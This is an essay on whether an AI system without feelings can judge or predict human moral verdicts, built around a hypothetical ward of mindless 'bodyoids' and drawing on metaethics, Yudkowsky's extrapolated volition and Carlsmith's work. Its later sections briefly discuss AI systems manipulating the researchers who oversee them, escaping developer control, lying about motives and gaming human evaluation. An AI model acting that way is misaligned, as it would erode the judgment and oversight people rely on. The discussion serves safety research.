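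A fuller experiment would collect ratings from several hundred people and from one family of models, including a small and a large model, each before and after post-training. The post-trained models would answer both with and without reasoning first. The researchers would invent practices that nobody has written about and describe each in four versions: an original, a rewording with the same meaning, one that changes how much harm the practice does, and one that keeps the harm the same but changes something people are likely to have feelings about. For bodyoids, for instance, the bodies might have faces in one version but not in another. People and models would answer factual questions about each case before giving a verdict. The researchers would also vary the order and labels of the answer options.

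If the cause is shallow reading, a model's verdicts should go wrong mostly where it also gets the factual questions wrong, and having it reason before it answers should help. If the cause is training, the pretrained model's verdicts should be closer to people's than the finished model's are. If the cause is missing affect, even the largest model should answer the factual questions correctly and adjust to changes in harm as people do, but react too little to the faces.

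The researchers could then strengthen the model's internal pattern for disgust while it reads, as Anthropic's researchers did with other emotions. If this closed the gap on the faces, and strengthening an unrelated emotion did not, the model's disgust was probably too weak to do what disgust does in people. Developers might then be able to supply the functional state the model lacked. If the gap remained, the result would be harder to interpret, because the pattern might not be a good copy of disgust.

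As a further check, researchers could ask each model how much people would mind the faces. A model that predicted this accurately but left it out of its own verdict would have the wrong weight, in the terms of the earlier toy model, and developers could probably correct that by instruction or training. A model that predicted too little aversion would be harder to correct, because developers would have to ask people.

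## If the two extensions differ, which one is mistaken

Suppose a hospital ethics committee and an AI system that feels nothing have both studied the bodyoid ward for a year. They agree about what the bodies are, how many patients the organs would save and who would object, and neither has made a logical error. The system concludes that the hospital may keep the bodies, but the committee concludes that it may not. According to step 6 of the objection, the system's verdict departs from human values rather than correcting them. Whether that is right depends on what would make keeping the bodies wrong, and philosophers have given very different answers to that question.

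| Theory | What would make keeping bodyoids wrong |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | A moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks or feels about it |
| Simple subjectivism | The judge would disapprove of it |
| Ideal observer theory | Any fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it |
| Fitting response theories | It merits a response such as indignation |
| Humean constructivism | The judgment that one has reason not to do it holds up against the rest of one's own values |

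### If moral facts don't depend on minds

A realist can easily accept that the machine is right and the committee wrong. Many people in the ancient world were comfortable living among slaves, and a realist would say slavery was still wrong. The committee may be making the opposite mistake by feeling strongly opposed to something harmless. The machine's verdict would then both depart from human values and correct them. But the realist has to explain how the machine could have found out that the committee was wrong.

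Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, challenged realists to say how evolution's influence on human values relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. Guardo sets out the two possible answers in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. If the realist says there is no relation, then natural selection pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and any match would be luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Alternatively, the realist can say that evolution favored ancestors who grasped moral truths, much as it favored fast cheetahs. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Ancestors who felt they ought to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not that feeling matched an independent truth.

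A machine has no such ancestors, but the same problem applies to it. Neither pretraining nor post-training rewards a model for finding a moral truth that people have missed. If human values are mistaken, a machine that learned from them starts out mistaken too. Reasoning would correct it only if all good reasoners converge on the same values, which Michael Smith could not show.

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. If he is right, feelings may help people detect moral facts. The committee's recoil would then be evidence from a source the machine doesn't have, which would make it harder to side with the machine.

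Other realists don't rely on tracking. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that T. M. Scanlon's realism avoids Street's dilemma in its original form, but argues that it faces another version. A realist might also start from a claim that almost nobody doubts, such as that severe pain is bad. If that claim is true, evolution pushed people towards a truth by making them hate pain, and a machine that learned the claim from people learned something true. But the ward involves no pain, and the claim doesn't settle whether anything else is bad.

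Guardo also points out a gap in Street's argument. Street dismisses the idea that people know almost nothing about what they have reason to do, but that idea could be true even if it is unattractive. There may be moral truths that neither people nor machines can discover. If realism is true, then, the machine may have corrected the committee, but realism so far gives the committee no way to tell.

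### Whether the two even disagree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates simple subjectivism with a judge called Mary. Something is wrong-for-Mary if she would disapprove of it once she knew about it. On this theory, the ward is wrong for the committee, but nothing, including torture and bodyoids, is wrong for a machine that never disapproves of anything. If the machine's verdict is only that the ward isn't wrong-for-the-machine, both verdicts are true. The two sides then disagree no more than someone who likes olives and someone who doesn't, and the machine's verdict is of no use to the committee. If its verdict is that the ward isn't wrong for the committee, the two sides do disagree, and the machine has mispredicted how the members would react.

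This would make step 6 easy to defend, but few philosophers accept the theory in this form. It implies that slavery would become right if people came to approve of it, when it is more natural to say that people would have become worse. It also leaves too little room for moral error, because people could correct almost any mistake by examining their own feelings more carefully. An influential machine makes the first problem more pressing. If it persuaded people to stop minding the ward, it would make its own verdict true just by talking to them.

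### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth's 1952 theory avoids these problems by appealing to an imagined observer instead of the actual judge. Kawall explains that, on this kind of theory, acts are right because the observer would favor them, and the observer doesn't merely identify acts that are already right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that a theory like Firth's allows real disagreement even though it ties moral truth to a state of mind. Everyone makes a claim about the same kind of observer, so the committee and the machine can't both be right.

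Firth gave the observer six characteristics:

- omniscient, knowing every non-moral fact;
- omnipercipient, able to imagine all of those facts vividly;
- disinterested, with no stake in the outcome for any particular person;
- dispassionate, with no emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred;
- consistent;
- normal in all other respects.

An advanced machine might come close to Firth's ideal observer in most respects. It could know far more than a committee deciding who gets a kidney, and it would have no relative on the waiting list. But Firth also requires the observer to be an otherwise normal human being, and a machine isn't one. The observer's other characteristics mostly remove sources of error from its reactions. An observer with no feelings would have no reactions to correct, so on Firth's theory nothing would be right or wrong.

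This creates a tension, because normal people aren't dispassionate. Firth resolved it by defining "dispassionate" narrowly. A dispassionate observer lacks only the emotions that people direct at particular individuals as such, and can still feel compassion for anyone who suffers. This definition removes the contradiction but makes the observer a rather strange person. People usually learn compassion among particular people they love, and it is hard to say how someone who had never loved anyone would react to a hospital ward. The definition also doesn't exclude the committee's disgust, which isn't aimed at any individual.

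Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, would drop the requirement altogether. She argues that an ideal moral reaction has to come from a passionate being, because passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions within human grasp. Motivation matters less here, since the committee could act on a verdict that didn't move whoever gave it. Her other reason is better, because the members have some idea how a calmer, better-informed person would feel about the ward, but it makes no sense for them to ask how a being that feels nothing would feel about it.

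Richard Brandt raised a more serious difficulty in 1955. Two observers could have all six characteristics and still react differently because they started with different attitudes. One might come from a place where families wash and sit with their dead, and the other from a place where strangers take the body away at once. Each knows everything about the other's customs, and neither is biased or inconsistent. If one condemns the ward and the other doesn't, there is no fact about whether it is wrong, so the committee and the machine have both claimed too much.

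A defender of Firth can reduce the disagreement by holding the starting point fixed. The philosopher David Wiggins suggested starting from the sentiments that are normal among people as they actually are. The ward would then not become acceptable just because people got used to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to slavery. Normal sentiments include a strong desire not to be at other people's mercy, so the observer would condemn slavery even if most people came to approve of it. But people have no comparably settled sentiment about mindless bodies, so starting from today's sentiments may do little to reduce the disagreement about them.

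David Enoch has asked why anyone should idealize the observer. Information and impartiality help people find independent moral facts if there are any, but if there are none, the purpose of idealizing is unclear. David Hume could answer that people correct their feelings because they would otherwise keep contradicting one another. This is a good reason for people who feel differently and have to live together. It also explains why the theory can't simply replace people with a better-informed machine, since the corrections address a problem that only beings with sentiments have.

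### Whether a judge can recognize a response it can't have

On John McDowell's view, an act is wrong if it merits a certain response, such as indignation, whether or not anyone responds that way. Similarly, a joke can be funny even if nobody laughs at it. So to be right about the ward, the machine needs only to recognize whether indignation is merited, not to feel it.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's version of this view looks fairly open to machines. Yao (2024) explains in *Priorities* that they start from what psychologists can observe about an emotion, such as what sets it off, how it feels and what it makes people want to do. From this they work out how the emotion presents its object. Anger presents something as an offense, so anger is fitting if the thing really is one. A machine could do most of this research. It could also learn to discard the wrong kind of reason. The fact that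 the organs save lives may be a reason to wish the committee felt no disgust, but it doesn't show that the ward isn't disgusting. The machine could also learn that fitting disgust isn't enough to make something wrong, since sewers are disgusting but not wrong.

But people disagree about which reasons are of the right kind. D'Arms and Jacobson imagine that Ben is ashamed of his parents because they were poor immigrants. Beth tells him not to be, since he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think this is the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't bear on whether his parents are shameful. Yao thinks it may be the right kind. Beth may mean that people with good values base their self-esteem only on what they are responsible for, and so would see nothing shameful in having poor immigrant parents. Deciding who is right requires a view about what self-esteem should depend on, which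 psychological research can't supply.

Yao traces this to McDowell's claim that nobody can fully grasp a concept such as "shameful" without at least partly adopting the values that give it a point. An outsider can learn which things a community finds shameful, but only someone who sees why those things count as shameful can apply the concept to new cases. McDowell compares learning to see reasons of this kind to a conversion, because it changes what a person cares about as well as what she believes. If he is right, the machine can't tell what response the ward merits, however much it has read.

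He seems to be right that people need more than a list, but it is less clear that they need feelings. He requires that the values influence the judge, and a functional emotion might have that effect. The claim also raises a problem for human judgment. If only insiders understand a concept such as "family honor", then outsiders who condemn honor killings don't fully understand what they are condemning. A defender can answer that the outsiders understand "murder" well enough to condemn the killings.

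McDowell's approach also suggests that the committee's difficulty may be a lack of concepts. He imagines a woman in a society where all moral talk is manipulation. She couldn't give anyone a moral reason even if she wanted to, because all the moral words in her language manipulate. She would need a richer moral language and people who used it honestly. A theory of what makes moral claims true wouldn't help her. The committee has the concepts "person" and "corpse", and a bodyoid is neither. A machine could propose a new concept, but people would have to use it for some time before anyone could say what a bodyoid merits.

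### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street's *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010) gives a different account of what would settle the matter. It explains constructivism in terms of the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values some things. On this view, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has this reason withstands scrutiny in light of her other judgments about reasons. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, thinks that some moral judgments would survive this test from every possible standpoint. Street, following Hume, thinks that none would, and that people share reasons only because they happen to share a human nature. On Street's view, a perfectly coherent Caligula would have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun.

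The committee and the machine can follow the same procedure and reach different conclusions. Suppose the chair of the committee thinks that a human body deserves respect whether or not it has ever had a mind. She checks this against her other values and finds that it conflicts with her wish to save the patients but fits her belief that students shouldn't practice on a corpse without permission. After a year she still holds it. The machine starts with the values of saving lives and preventing pain, checks the ward against both and finds nothing wrong. Neither has skipped a step, but they started with different values, and the procedure only tests whether values fit together.

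One of Street's eccentrics is based on Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, which Parfit thought plainly irrational. Street calls him Indy and fills in his psychology. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, perhaps as a monk does when walking on hot coals, so his preference begins to make sense. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies by giving Indy another choice. An experience machine can make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, with his detachment removed, or moderately on Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would look as irrational as before.

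The reply works against Indy because he can suffer, but not against a machine that feels nothing, because there is no experience to confront it with. Such a machine could only have a reason to prevent the suffering of others. Walden describes a dispute among constructivists over whether someone has a reason to ease suffering when nothing in their own point of view supports it. Street's side holds that they don't. That view has the alarming implication that a machine with no concern for suffering would not be mistaken to ignore it.

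Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, thinks constructivists can answer the objection from coherent monsters completely, without accepting any counterintuitive result. He also suggests counting only the values a person holds during peak experiences, such as watching the sunrise from Mount Kilimanjaro and feeling boundless love for all conscious creatures. A machine without feelings would have no such experiences. But a bodyoid isn't conscious, so this love would not extend to it, and the committee might agree with the machine even after such an experience.

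Constructivism gives step 6 its best support, because on this theory the machine's verdict follows from its own values and the committee has no reason to follow it. But Mitchell stresses that constructivism also allows people to be badly wrong about their own reasons, because they may misunderstand the facts or what their values imply. A machine that reasoned from the committee's values, including the members' feelings about bodies, could find and correct such mistakes. To tell whether a verdict was a correction of this kind or only followed from the machine's own values, the members would have to know which values the machine had reasoned from. Debating with the machine might not tell them. Guardo argues that a reasoner with unusual standards of evidence could coherently remain a realist, so a machine might be sincerely convinced that it had found facts when it had only worked out its own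 values.

### Disgust

The machine considered so far lacks every sentiment. But a sentimentalist may care much more about some sentiments than others, and philosophers have criticized disgust more than any other.

Leon Kass defended revulsion as a moral guide in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, but he thought that in crucial cases it expressed a wisdom people can't fully put into words. He asked whether any argument fully accounts for the horror of incest between father and daughter, even with consent, or of eating human flesh. He thought that someone who demands a reason before taking such horror seriously has already lost something.

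Martha Nussbaum replied to this kind of argument in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She thinks disgust is about contamination, and people feel it towards whatever reminds them that they are animals and will die. It often persists even when people know the facts. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, people didn't want to drink juice that a sterilized cockroach had been in, though they knew it was safe. Worse, societies have directed disgust at Jews, women, gay men and people of low caste, and used it to justify oppressing them. She wants lawmakers to rely instead on indignation, which is a response to harm and which other people can assess.

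Nussbaum has the stronger argument where people are concerned. Kass offers no way to tell wise repugnance from the revulsion that many Americans once felt at interracial marriage, and those who felt it were just as sure. Nussbaum's case against disgust also doesn't depend on the experiments with foul smells, so their weak results don't affect it. But using her remedy on the ward would decide the question in advance. If only harm counts, and nobody can harm a bodyoid, the committee has nothing to be indignant about. The members could more reasonably treat their disgust as a prompt to look for a reason, and give it less weight the longer they look without finding one. A machine without disgust would lack that prompt, so it would miss some real wrongs but also avoid many false alarms.

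### Empathy

Paul Bloom and Jesse Prinz have both argued against relying on empathy, mainly because it favors people who are near, familiar or appealing. Bloom discusses an experiment, published in 1995 by Daniel Batson and his colleagues, in which volunteers heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness on a waiting list for treatment. Volunteers who were told to imagine how she felt were much more likely to move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more. A machine without this bias might well make better decisions on a transplant ward.

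Defenders of empathy follow Hume in saying that people can correct it. They also have evidence that empathy is not the only cause of the bias. In 2011 Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne reported that people felt less for eight suffering children than for one when they expected to be asked for money, but not when they expected no request. The volunteers seem to have held back their feelings because they thought caring about eight children would cost them a lot of money. If so, people could partly correct the bias by changing what they expect empathy to require of them.

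The critics of empathy give little support to the judgments of a machine that feels nothing, though. Bloom wants people to rely on compassion, by which he means caring about others without sharing their pain, together with reasoning about how to help. Prinz prefers emotions such as anger. Both recommend one sentiment over another. If Bloom is right, a machine that lacked empathy but had something that worked like compassion would judge better than most people. A machine that lacked both wouldn't be biased toward Sheri Summers, but only because it wouldn't care about any child on the list.

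### Aversion to suffering

A blog post called *Mattering* makes the strongest claim about this sentiment. It says that nothing would matter in a universe of zombies, which behave like living things but feel nothing, or in a universe that contained only pleasure. If that is right, suffering gives everything else its importance. The claim about pleasure is hard to believe, because someone who lost most of her pleasure would have lost something good even if she felt no worse.

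The claim about zombies is more plausible, but it concerns the beings whose lives are at stake, not the one judging. Even if things matter only when someone has feelings, eight billion people have them, and an unfeeling machine could still be right about what matters to those people. The machine does need to give their suffering weight, because without that, probably no human value would survive in recognizable form.

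Some values that people hold, such as truth, are not about suffering. Many people would rather not live under a happy delusion, even one they would never discover. A reasoner indifferent to suffering could care about truth too, but it would have no reason to break a diagnosis gently, or to keep quiet about a dead man's affair in front of his children. It could value fairness and be satisfied if everyone were equally miserable. Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought that people grow through suffering, is not a counterexample, because he valued suffering for what it makes possible, whereas someone indifferent to it wouldn't see that the growth had required any sacrifice.

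### Keeping some sentiments and not others

These differences suggest that step 6 holds for only some divergences. If a machine disagrees with people because it gives suffering no weight, it has departed from human values, and people should reject its verdict. If it disagrees because it lacks the bias in empathy, it has probably corrected those values, so long as it still cares about the people involved. If it disagrees because it lacks disgust, people should presume a correction when the disgust is aimed at other people, and otherwise look for a reason behind the disgust. The commenter lump1 similarly wanted a machine with more sympathy than people have and less of the emotions that lead them astray.

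One objection is that people use their sentiments to decide which sentiments to keep. Nussbaum's case against disgust depends on indignation at the harm disgust has done to despised groups. Bloom's case against empathy depends on concern for the children Sheri Summers would displace. A person with more disgust and less indignation might choose differently and feel just as justified.

People can use some of their sentiments to correct others without arguing in a vicious circle, just as they can use a ruler to correct an optical illusion even though they have to look at the ruler. A person can reasonably discount a sentiment that conflicts with most of her others and that she would be ashamed to act on. A machine without feelings has no sentiments to check in this way. It would have to rely on someone else's selection of which sentiments to trust, and people disagree about that selection; Kass,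 for example, would keep disgust.

D'Arms and Jacobson offer a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. They say that emotions give people real reasons to act if all normal people have them and they are hard to get rid of. Disgust would meet this standard. Yao points out that it leaves gratitude, love and hope off the provisional list, and that a concern can be hard to get rid of without being one that anyone ought to have. Hostility to strangers, for example, might also meet the standard.

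Applying the selective position to bodyoids also requires knowing what the committee's recoil is. If it is disgust at bodies that breathe with nobody inside, the members should keep looking for a reason and drop their objection if they find none. If it is respect for the human form, neither Nussbaum's argument nor Bloom's applies, and a machine without that respect lacks something that people may value on reflection. The members could find the two feelings hard to tell apart, so they might ask themselves whether they would mind less if the bodies looked nothing like people, or if the hospital treated each one with ceremony. Ceremony would probably do little to reduce disgust, but it might satisfy respect.

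## Whether a machine's moral conclusions can be endorsed before they are known

A hospital could ask an AI system whether keeping the bodies in the bodyoid ward is wrong, or whether the townspeople would think so if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. Step 6 of the objection is that people should not endorse the machine's answer in advance. A lack of feeling is a much better reason to distrust the answer to the first question than the answer to the second.

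### Judging and predicting

Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good must make its own moral judgments. The objection applies directly to such a machine, because the machine would judge the ward by whatever values it has.

A machine that only predicts human verdicts doesn't need to share the feelings behind them, just as a man who hates olives can know that his daughter will like them. The objection affects this machine less directly, in two ways. First, the machine may mispredict what people would feel, which is the error in predicted aversion from the toy model. Second, someone has to specify whose verdict it should predict. The committee members already know what they think now, so they want to know what they would think with more facts, more time, and perhaps calmer feelings. Philosophers call such a set of improvements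 an idealization. If it leaves out something the members care about, even a perfect prediction will mislead them.

In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu propose a machine that would be dispassionate, disinterested and consistent, like Roderick Firth's ideal observer, but would take the user's own principles and values into account. This could work well for values the user can state. But a committee member who has never put her respect for human bodies into words would have to rely on the advisor to infer it from her reactions.

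On some theories, judging what is right and predicting what someone would conclude after enough thought are the same task. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* identifies what is right with the result of extending a person's present way of deciding by giving her more knowledge, more arguments and a better understanding of herself. If a trustworthy machine predicts that she would turn against eating cows after enough thought, its prediction is evidence about whether eating cows is right. The theory starts from her mind as it is now, so a pill that made her want to murder children would not make murder right. Likewise, a machine could not make its verdict on the ward true by talking people out of their disgust. A realist would still distinguish the two tasks, because people might think for as long as they liked and still be mistaken.

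### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed that a powerful AI should first work out what humankind would want under four conditions, then act on the wishes that agree.

| Condition | Yudkowsky's illustration | What it might change about the ward |
|---|---|---|
| People knew more | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B | They would know how the work affects the nurses |
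| They thought faster | With another week of thought, someone finds a simpler way to reach a banana | They would see which other uses of the bodies their principles allow |
| They were more the people they wished they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing | Someone ashamed of her disgust might lose it |
| They had grown up farther together | The system models people influencing one another, and not each person alone in a padded cell | They would have compared their reactions over many years |

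The system extrapolates human feelings along with arguments and culture. Feelings also affect how much a wish counts. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, though later in the essay he doubts that such rules belong in the starting design.

Yudkowsky agrees with sentimentalists about the danger of leaving feelings out. He imagines human psychology as a sum of drives, U1 to U245. A programmer who gave a machine ten moral principles would capture rough versions of ten drives at best, and the machine would disregard the other 235. He adds that most people who propose such lists would transfer only ten statements, without the emotions that human listeners use to interpret them.

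Someone still has to decide which feelings to keep. A designer could keep compassion and remove hatred, but Yudkowsky points out that preferring compassion is itself a human judgment. He would have the system look for that judgment in people's own wish to be better. Fred's hatred would lose its influence because Fred rejects killing out of hatred and would reject it more firmly as he matured.

This is a good answer for Fred, whose considered view is clear. It helps less with a committee member who is embarrassed by her disgust but suspects she is embarrassed only because she wants to seem modern. Arbital does not settle which parts of a person should control the others. The programmers would have to make at least a provisional choice, and Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable results.

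He uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's wish is, and "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself. The town's wish might be muddled if people would resent the ward once it opened but would also resent not having one when a child died waiting for a kidney. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. When spread and muddle are too great, the system should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

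Yudkowsky also replies to the worry that human judgment depends on something no machine can reproduce. If it does, he says, the system would detect that it couldn't predict human moral judgments, and the project would fail early and harmlessly. But the failure could stay hidden, as in the toy model, if the system predicted every familiar verdict correctly and went wrong only on the ward. His other safeguard, which is more useful to a sentimentalist, would require the system to stop if it predicted that people would not want a machine to extrapolate their wishes at all. The system might therefore have to shut down if enough people would accept step 6 on reflection.

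### Muehlhauser's forecasts of his own values

Luke Muehlhauser developed a more personal procedure, which he calls empathic metaethics, while working for the Open Philanthropy Project. He starts from the fact that people may not know what they mean by "right" and need help to find out. He treats his judgments about which beings matter morally as forecasts of what he would value after an idealization. He imagines this idealization as thousands of computer copies of his brain spending a very long time learning facts, hearing arguments, having experiences in different orders and talking with people who hold other values. The copies then advise him, and he can reject their advice.

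The copies would have the same feelings he would, so the procedure still relies on sentiment. His present feelings are also evidence for the forecast. He treats his intuitions as data that come partly from his moral principles and partly from errors, such as an innate disgust at spiders that he doesn't endorse.

He borrows Nick Beckstead's comparison between choosing moral principles and fitting a curve to measurements. A curve that passes through every point predicts badly because it fits the errors as well as the truth, but a simple line that ignores the points also predicts badly. If the errors in a person's judgments about cases are large, or all push in one direction, the person should give more weight to how plausible each principle seemed before they looked at the cases.

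Suppose the ward scores 2 out of 10 for wrongness under the principle the committee member finds most plausible, but 8 by her gut reaction. If w is the weight she gives to the reaction, a simple forecast of her considered verdict is 8w + 2(1 − w). The forecast is 3.5 with a weight of 0.25 and 6.5 with a weight of 0.75. To choose the weight, she has to decide how often this kind of disgust misleads her. Collecting her reactions to other mindless bodies would help little, since the same error might affect them all.

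Muehlhauser looks for errors in his moral feelings by imagining how he would react if he had grown up where a practice was common, or in another century, or with a greater tendency to depression. He then considers whether whatever would have produced each reaction feels legitimate to him. The person therefore decides which of her feelings are distortions by relying on her other feelings. A machine that made the forecast for her would have to predict both her reactions and her feelings about what produced them. Muehlhauser would also make some forecasts he can check, such as what he will think about a case in two months.

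### Human judgments without the errors

A third proposal is closer to what developers could build now. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) want to use AI to correct human moral judgments, and their test case is how to allocate kidneys for transplant. They survey three ways of building human morality into AI: top-down methods, which start from principles; bottom-up methods, which learn from judgments about cases; and hybrids of the two. They propose a hybrid method with several steps.

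They list ignorance, inattention, confusion, powerful emotion and bias among the sources of error, and argue that these are distortions even by the standards of the people affected. When two sides accuse each other of such errors, the best way to settle the matter is to predict what each would conclude without those errors. The machine would then be helping people apply their own standards.

The argument works well for judgments that depend on ignorance, because hardly anyone wants to keep them. It works less well for judgments that depend on powerful emotion. Leon Kass, who defended repugnance as a moral guide, would not think a machine had corrected his view of cloning by removing his horror. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write of people being "overly emotional", which allows some emotion, but someone has to decide how much is too much. If the developers decide, they impose an outside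 standard after all. If each person decides, the machine will model Kass with his repugnance and Martha Nussbaum without hers, and the two may still disagree after the correction.

Partiality is easier to correct, because a volunteer who moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list would probably accept, after reading about the other children, that she had been unfair to them. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* describes a project in which Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg propose to use the judgments of many people to build algorithms that would inform human judgment, not replace it. This approach suits kidney allocation, because people have thought for a long time about who should get a kidney. They have barely begun to think about growing a body to supply one, so a survey of thousands of people would mostly collect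 first reactions.

### What Carlsmith requires of a machine

Carlsmith sets two conditions for AI systems that extend human concepts. They must be good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, which he calls capability, and they must actually do it, which he calls disposition. He expects any system that surpasses people at everything to have the capability. A sentimentalist could object that this assumes the point in dispute, because a system might surpass people at everything except working out how they would feel about something new. Even if Carlsmith is right, people may rely on AI systems for safety research before those systems are capable enough.

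He gives two reasons why disposition might be especially hard to secure in ethics. First, ethics may have no objectively good way to reason, whereas a subject such as engineering safety may have one that training on other tasks might push a system towards. Second, researchers can't check moral conclusions against later events, as they can with forecasts.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that most AI safety does not depend on subtle philosophy. It is easy to see that an AI system should not kill everyone, escape its developers' control or lie about its motives. People also often get moral questions wrong without disaster. Some cases are hard to classify because they lack what makes clear cases important. An example is a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation, which may or may not count as alive. In his view, a philosophical mistake is catastrophic only if it leads people more permanently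 down the wrong path. Opening the ward would probably not be such a mistake, because the hospital could close it again, although fewer people might want to after years of successful transplants.

Manipulation is more dangerous because it can damage the judgment people would need to notice the mistake. Carlsmith would like to leave other delicate questions until safe AI systems can help, perhaps by finding ways to build more human-like systems or to copy human brains in software. He worries that the question of manipulation can't be postponed in this way, because the systems that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

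In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith does not think a safe machine needs fully human-like motives. He compares such a machine to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough on ordinary photographs, including new ones, even though altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool it. A machine with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty might be reliable in the same way. He suspects that rejecting dishonest options requires less similarity to the human concept of honesty than maximizing honesty would, just as recognizing a cat in a new photograph requires less similarity to the human concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible.

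The same difference applies to predicted aversion. In the toy model, a person rated the ward 6.8. Suppose a machine gives aversion the same weight as that person, 0.8, and rejects anything it rates above 5. The true aversion is 8, but the machine will still reject the ward if it predicts anything above 5.75. If the hospital instead asks it to find the least objectionable of a thousand designs, the machine will tend to pick one whose aversion it has underestimated, because underestimating aversion makes a design look better than it is. A hospital that relies on such predictions should therefore use them to rule options out, and be much more careful about letting the machine search for the best one.

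Carlsmith uses "human-like motives" to mean motives that use human concepts. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible, in the ordinary sense of "paperclip", would qualify. His standard therefore doesn't require a machine to feel anything. John McDowell would reply that a machine can't extend a concept such as manipulation correctly unless it shares the concern that gives the concept its point. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he thinks human-like starting points matter most in subtle cases. He also says relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives would be extremely dangerous.

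### Whether Carlsmith understates the difficulty

Wei Dai replied in the forum discussion of Carlsmith's essay that the essay does not emphasize the difficulties enough. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and people have no ultimate standard to check it against. He doubts that human evaluations would stay reliable if a superhuman system were optimizing for a good score, and he finds the current methods for supervising such systems underwhelming. An AI system might also seem philosophically competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. Dai fears that if such systems overtook people in most other fields first, it would be too late to stop. He later saw a narrow way to avoid this, if the systems themselves recognize that they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications.

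Dai's other difficulty is that people disagree so much that a great deal of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone, or they could have AI systems reproduce the whole range of traditions or some compromise. Dai finds none of these options acceptable. Carlsmith answers that the goal is always relative to some person or group, but this gives everyone else no reason to accept the result. Dai thinks agreement would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works, convincing enough for everyone to accept. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he had granted that the problems might turn out to be easier than he fears, but he thought it unwise to rely on this.

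Another reader thought it might be a mistake to make reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy. A different reader called any world where the manipulation example is a real problem "absurdly dangerous," and wondered whether Carlsmith thinks a pause in AI development would be preferable but impossible.

### Checks on a predicted verdict

People can test a machine's predictions without settling these disputes first. Researchers could choose practices that are only just becoming possible and have the machine predict what a panel of people would conclude about them after several weeks of discussion. The predictions would stay in a sealed file until the panel had decided. A few clear failures would be a good reason not to trust the machine on similar questions.

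A run of successes would prove less. A machine that fails on 3 percent of cases still has about a 5 percent chance of matching the panel on 100 independent ones. The researchers also couldn't test the machine on cases that the panel can't understand, which are the ones people most need help with. A commenter in the discussion of *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* worries that progress on easier problems might give people a false sense of security. A panel also can't know after a few weeks how it would feel to live with the practice for years.

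Researchers can use paired rewordings of a case to test whether a machine's prediction depends on the meaning or only on the wording. Models have already failed such tests, so the check can give reason to distrust a machine. But a machine that interpreted every case correctly and always gave disgust too little weight would pass unless the researchers included changes that people have feelings about. Nobody can confirm that two descriptions mean the same thing if nobody understands the case. People's own answers may also depend on the wording, as Carlsmith expects in some cases of manipulation, and then the machine has no single human verdict to predict until someone chooses how to word the question.

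Researchers could also test a machine on moral changes that have already happened. For example, they could train a model only on texts written before 1780 and ask which accepted practices people would condemn a century later. The questions would have to include practices that people went on accepting, because otherwise a model could score well by predicting that people would condemn everything. Success would be strong evidence that a model can work out from people's writing which moral views their feelings will lead them to adopt.

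The historical record is a poor sample, though. There have been few great moral changes, and many shared causes. Later generations also chose which old texts to preserve, and may have favored writers whose views later prevailed. Even a perfect forecast would not show that a change was an improvement. Arbital suggests that the ancient Greeks would have asked a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. A model trained on Greek texts might predict that people would abandon this ideal, without showing whether a better-informed Greek would have abandoned it too. Muehlhauser similarly warns that the link between growing knowledge and wider moral concern is badly confounded and may be weak evidence about how his own values would change.

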